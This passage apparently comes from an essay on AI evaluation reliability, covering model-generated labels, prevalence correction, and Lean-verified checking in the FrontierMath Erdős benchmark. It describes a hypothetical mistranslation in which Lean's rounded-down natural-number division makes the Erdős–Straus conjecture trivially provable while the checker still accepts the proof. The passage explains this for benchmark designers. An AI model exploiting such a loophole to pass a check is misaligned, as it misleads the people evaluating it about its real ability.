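The simulations assume that the detector and the labelling model make mistakes independently. If the detector repeated all 198 of the labelling model's false alarms, it would appear to find 100% of the cases, and the perfect detector would still score 34%. Evaluating a model with labels from a related model is therefore especially risky when the condition is rare.

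Rogan and Gladen's formula can recover the number of real cases if the error rates are exactly right. The labels in the first example mark 2.98% of patients as ill, and the formula corrects this to 1%. But if the maintainer thinks the false-positive rate is 3% instead of 2%, the result is slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate. Even a correct total would not show which 198 labels are wrong, so the maintainer could not use it to correct the answer key.

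Experts could remove the false cases with little work by reading the 298 positive reports, but this would not find cases that the labelling model had missed. If the model had missed five of the 100 real cases, they would be among about 9,700 negative reports, and a random sample of 300 of those would have only about a one in seven chance of including any of them. Finding them would take a much larger sample, or a second method that selects reports likely to contain a missed case.

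### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can check the answer. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's collected problems, all unsolved when the benchmark was made. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra resolved two within the standard budget of $300 per conjecture, and four other models resolved none.

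As Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a program called Comparator compares each submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It rejects any submission that proves a different statement, changes a definition or relies on an unproved assumption beyond Lean's standard axioms. It then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. The result does not depend on a model's judgement of the argument, so shared misconceptions and a model's preference for its own style do not affect the marking.

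However, someone still has to translate the conjecture into Lean. Google DeepMind's open-source Formal Conjectures library already contained 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, which cover 17 problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who selected the problems, reviewed all 18 statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still warns that "we are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist", and says the organisation was looking for more experts to review the statements.

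A hypothetical translation mistake would make one of the 68 conjectures, the famous and still open Erdős–Straus conjecture, trivial to prove. The conjecture says that for every whole number n above 2, there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z such that 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. Lean rounds natural-number division down, so if the translation used it for these fractions, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 would all become 0. For any n above 4, 4/n would also be 0, so 2, 3 and 4 would satisfy the equation. For n = 3 or 4, 4/n would be 1, and 1, 2 and 3 would work. Comparator would accept this proof because it proves exactly the statement in the trusted copy.

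The original wording can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741, which refers to the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the claim for one definition of density and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. People can still disagree about which version Erdős meant even if all the accepted proofs are correct.

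A mistranslation that makes a conjecture easier will probably be found, since mathematicians will examine any solution to a well-known problem. One that makes it harder could go unnoticed, because a failed attempt looks the same whether the conjecture is difficult or mistranslated. In programming benchmarks, weak tests are instead hidden by successes, because an incorrect program can pass them just as a correct one does.

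Checking programs that do not use formal proofs can also have faults. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark, because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The checkers test whether a proposed object, such as a graph or polynomial, has the required properties. If no such object exists, which Epoch AI estimates is the case for 10–40% of the problems, no model can pass. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by also accepting disproofs.

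There are only 18 model-written statements, so experts can read them all instead of estimating an error rate from a sample. They could first write their own Lean versions from Erdős's wording, without seeing the model's, and then try to prove that each pair is equivalent. Lean can check those proofs too, but the experts still have to decide what Erdős meant.
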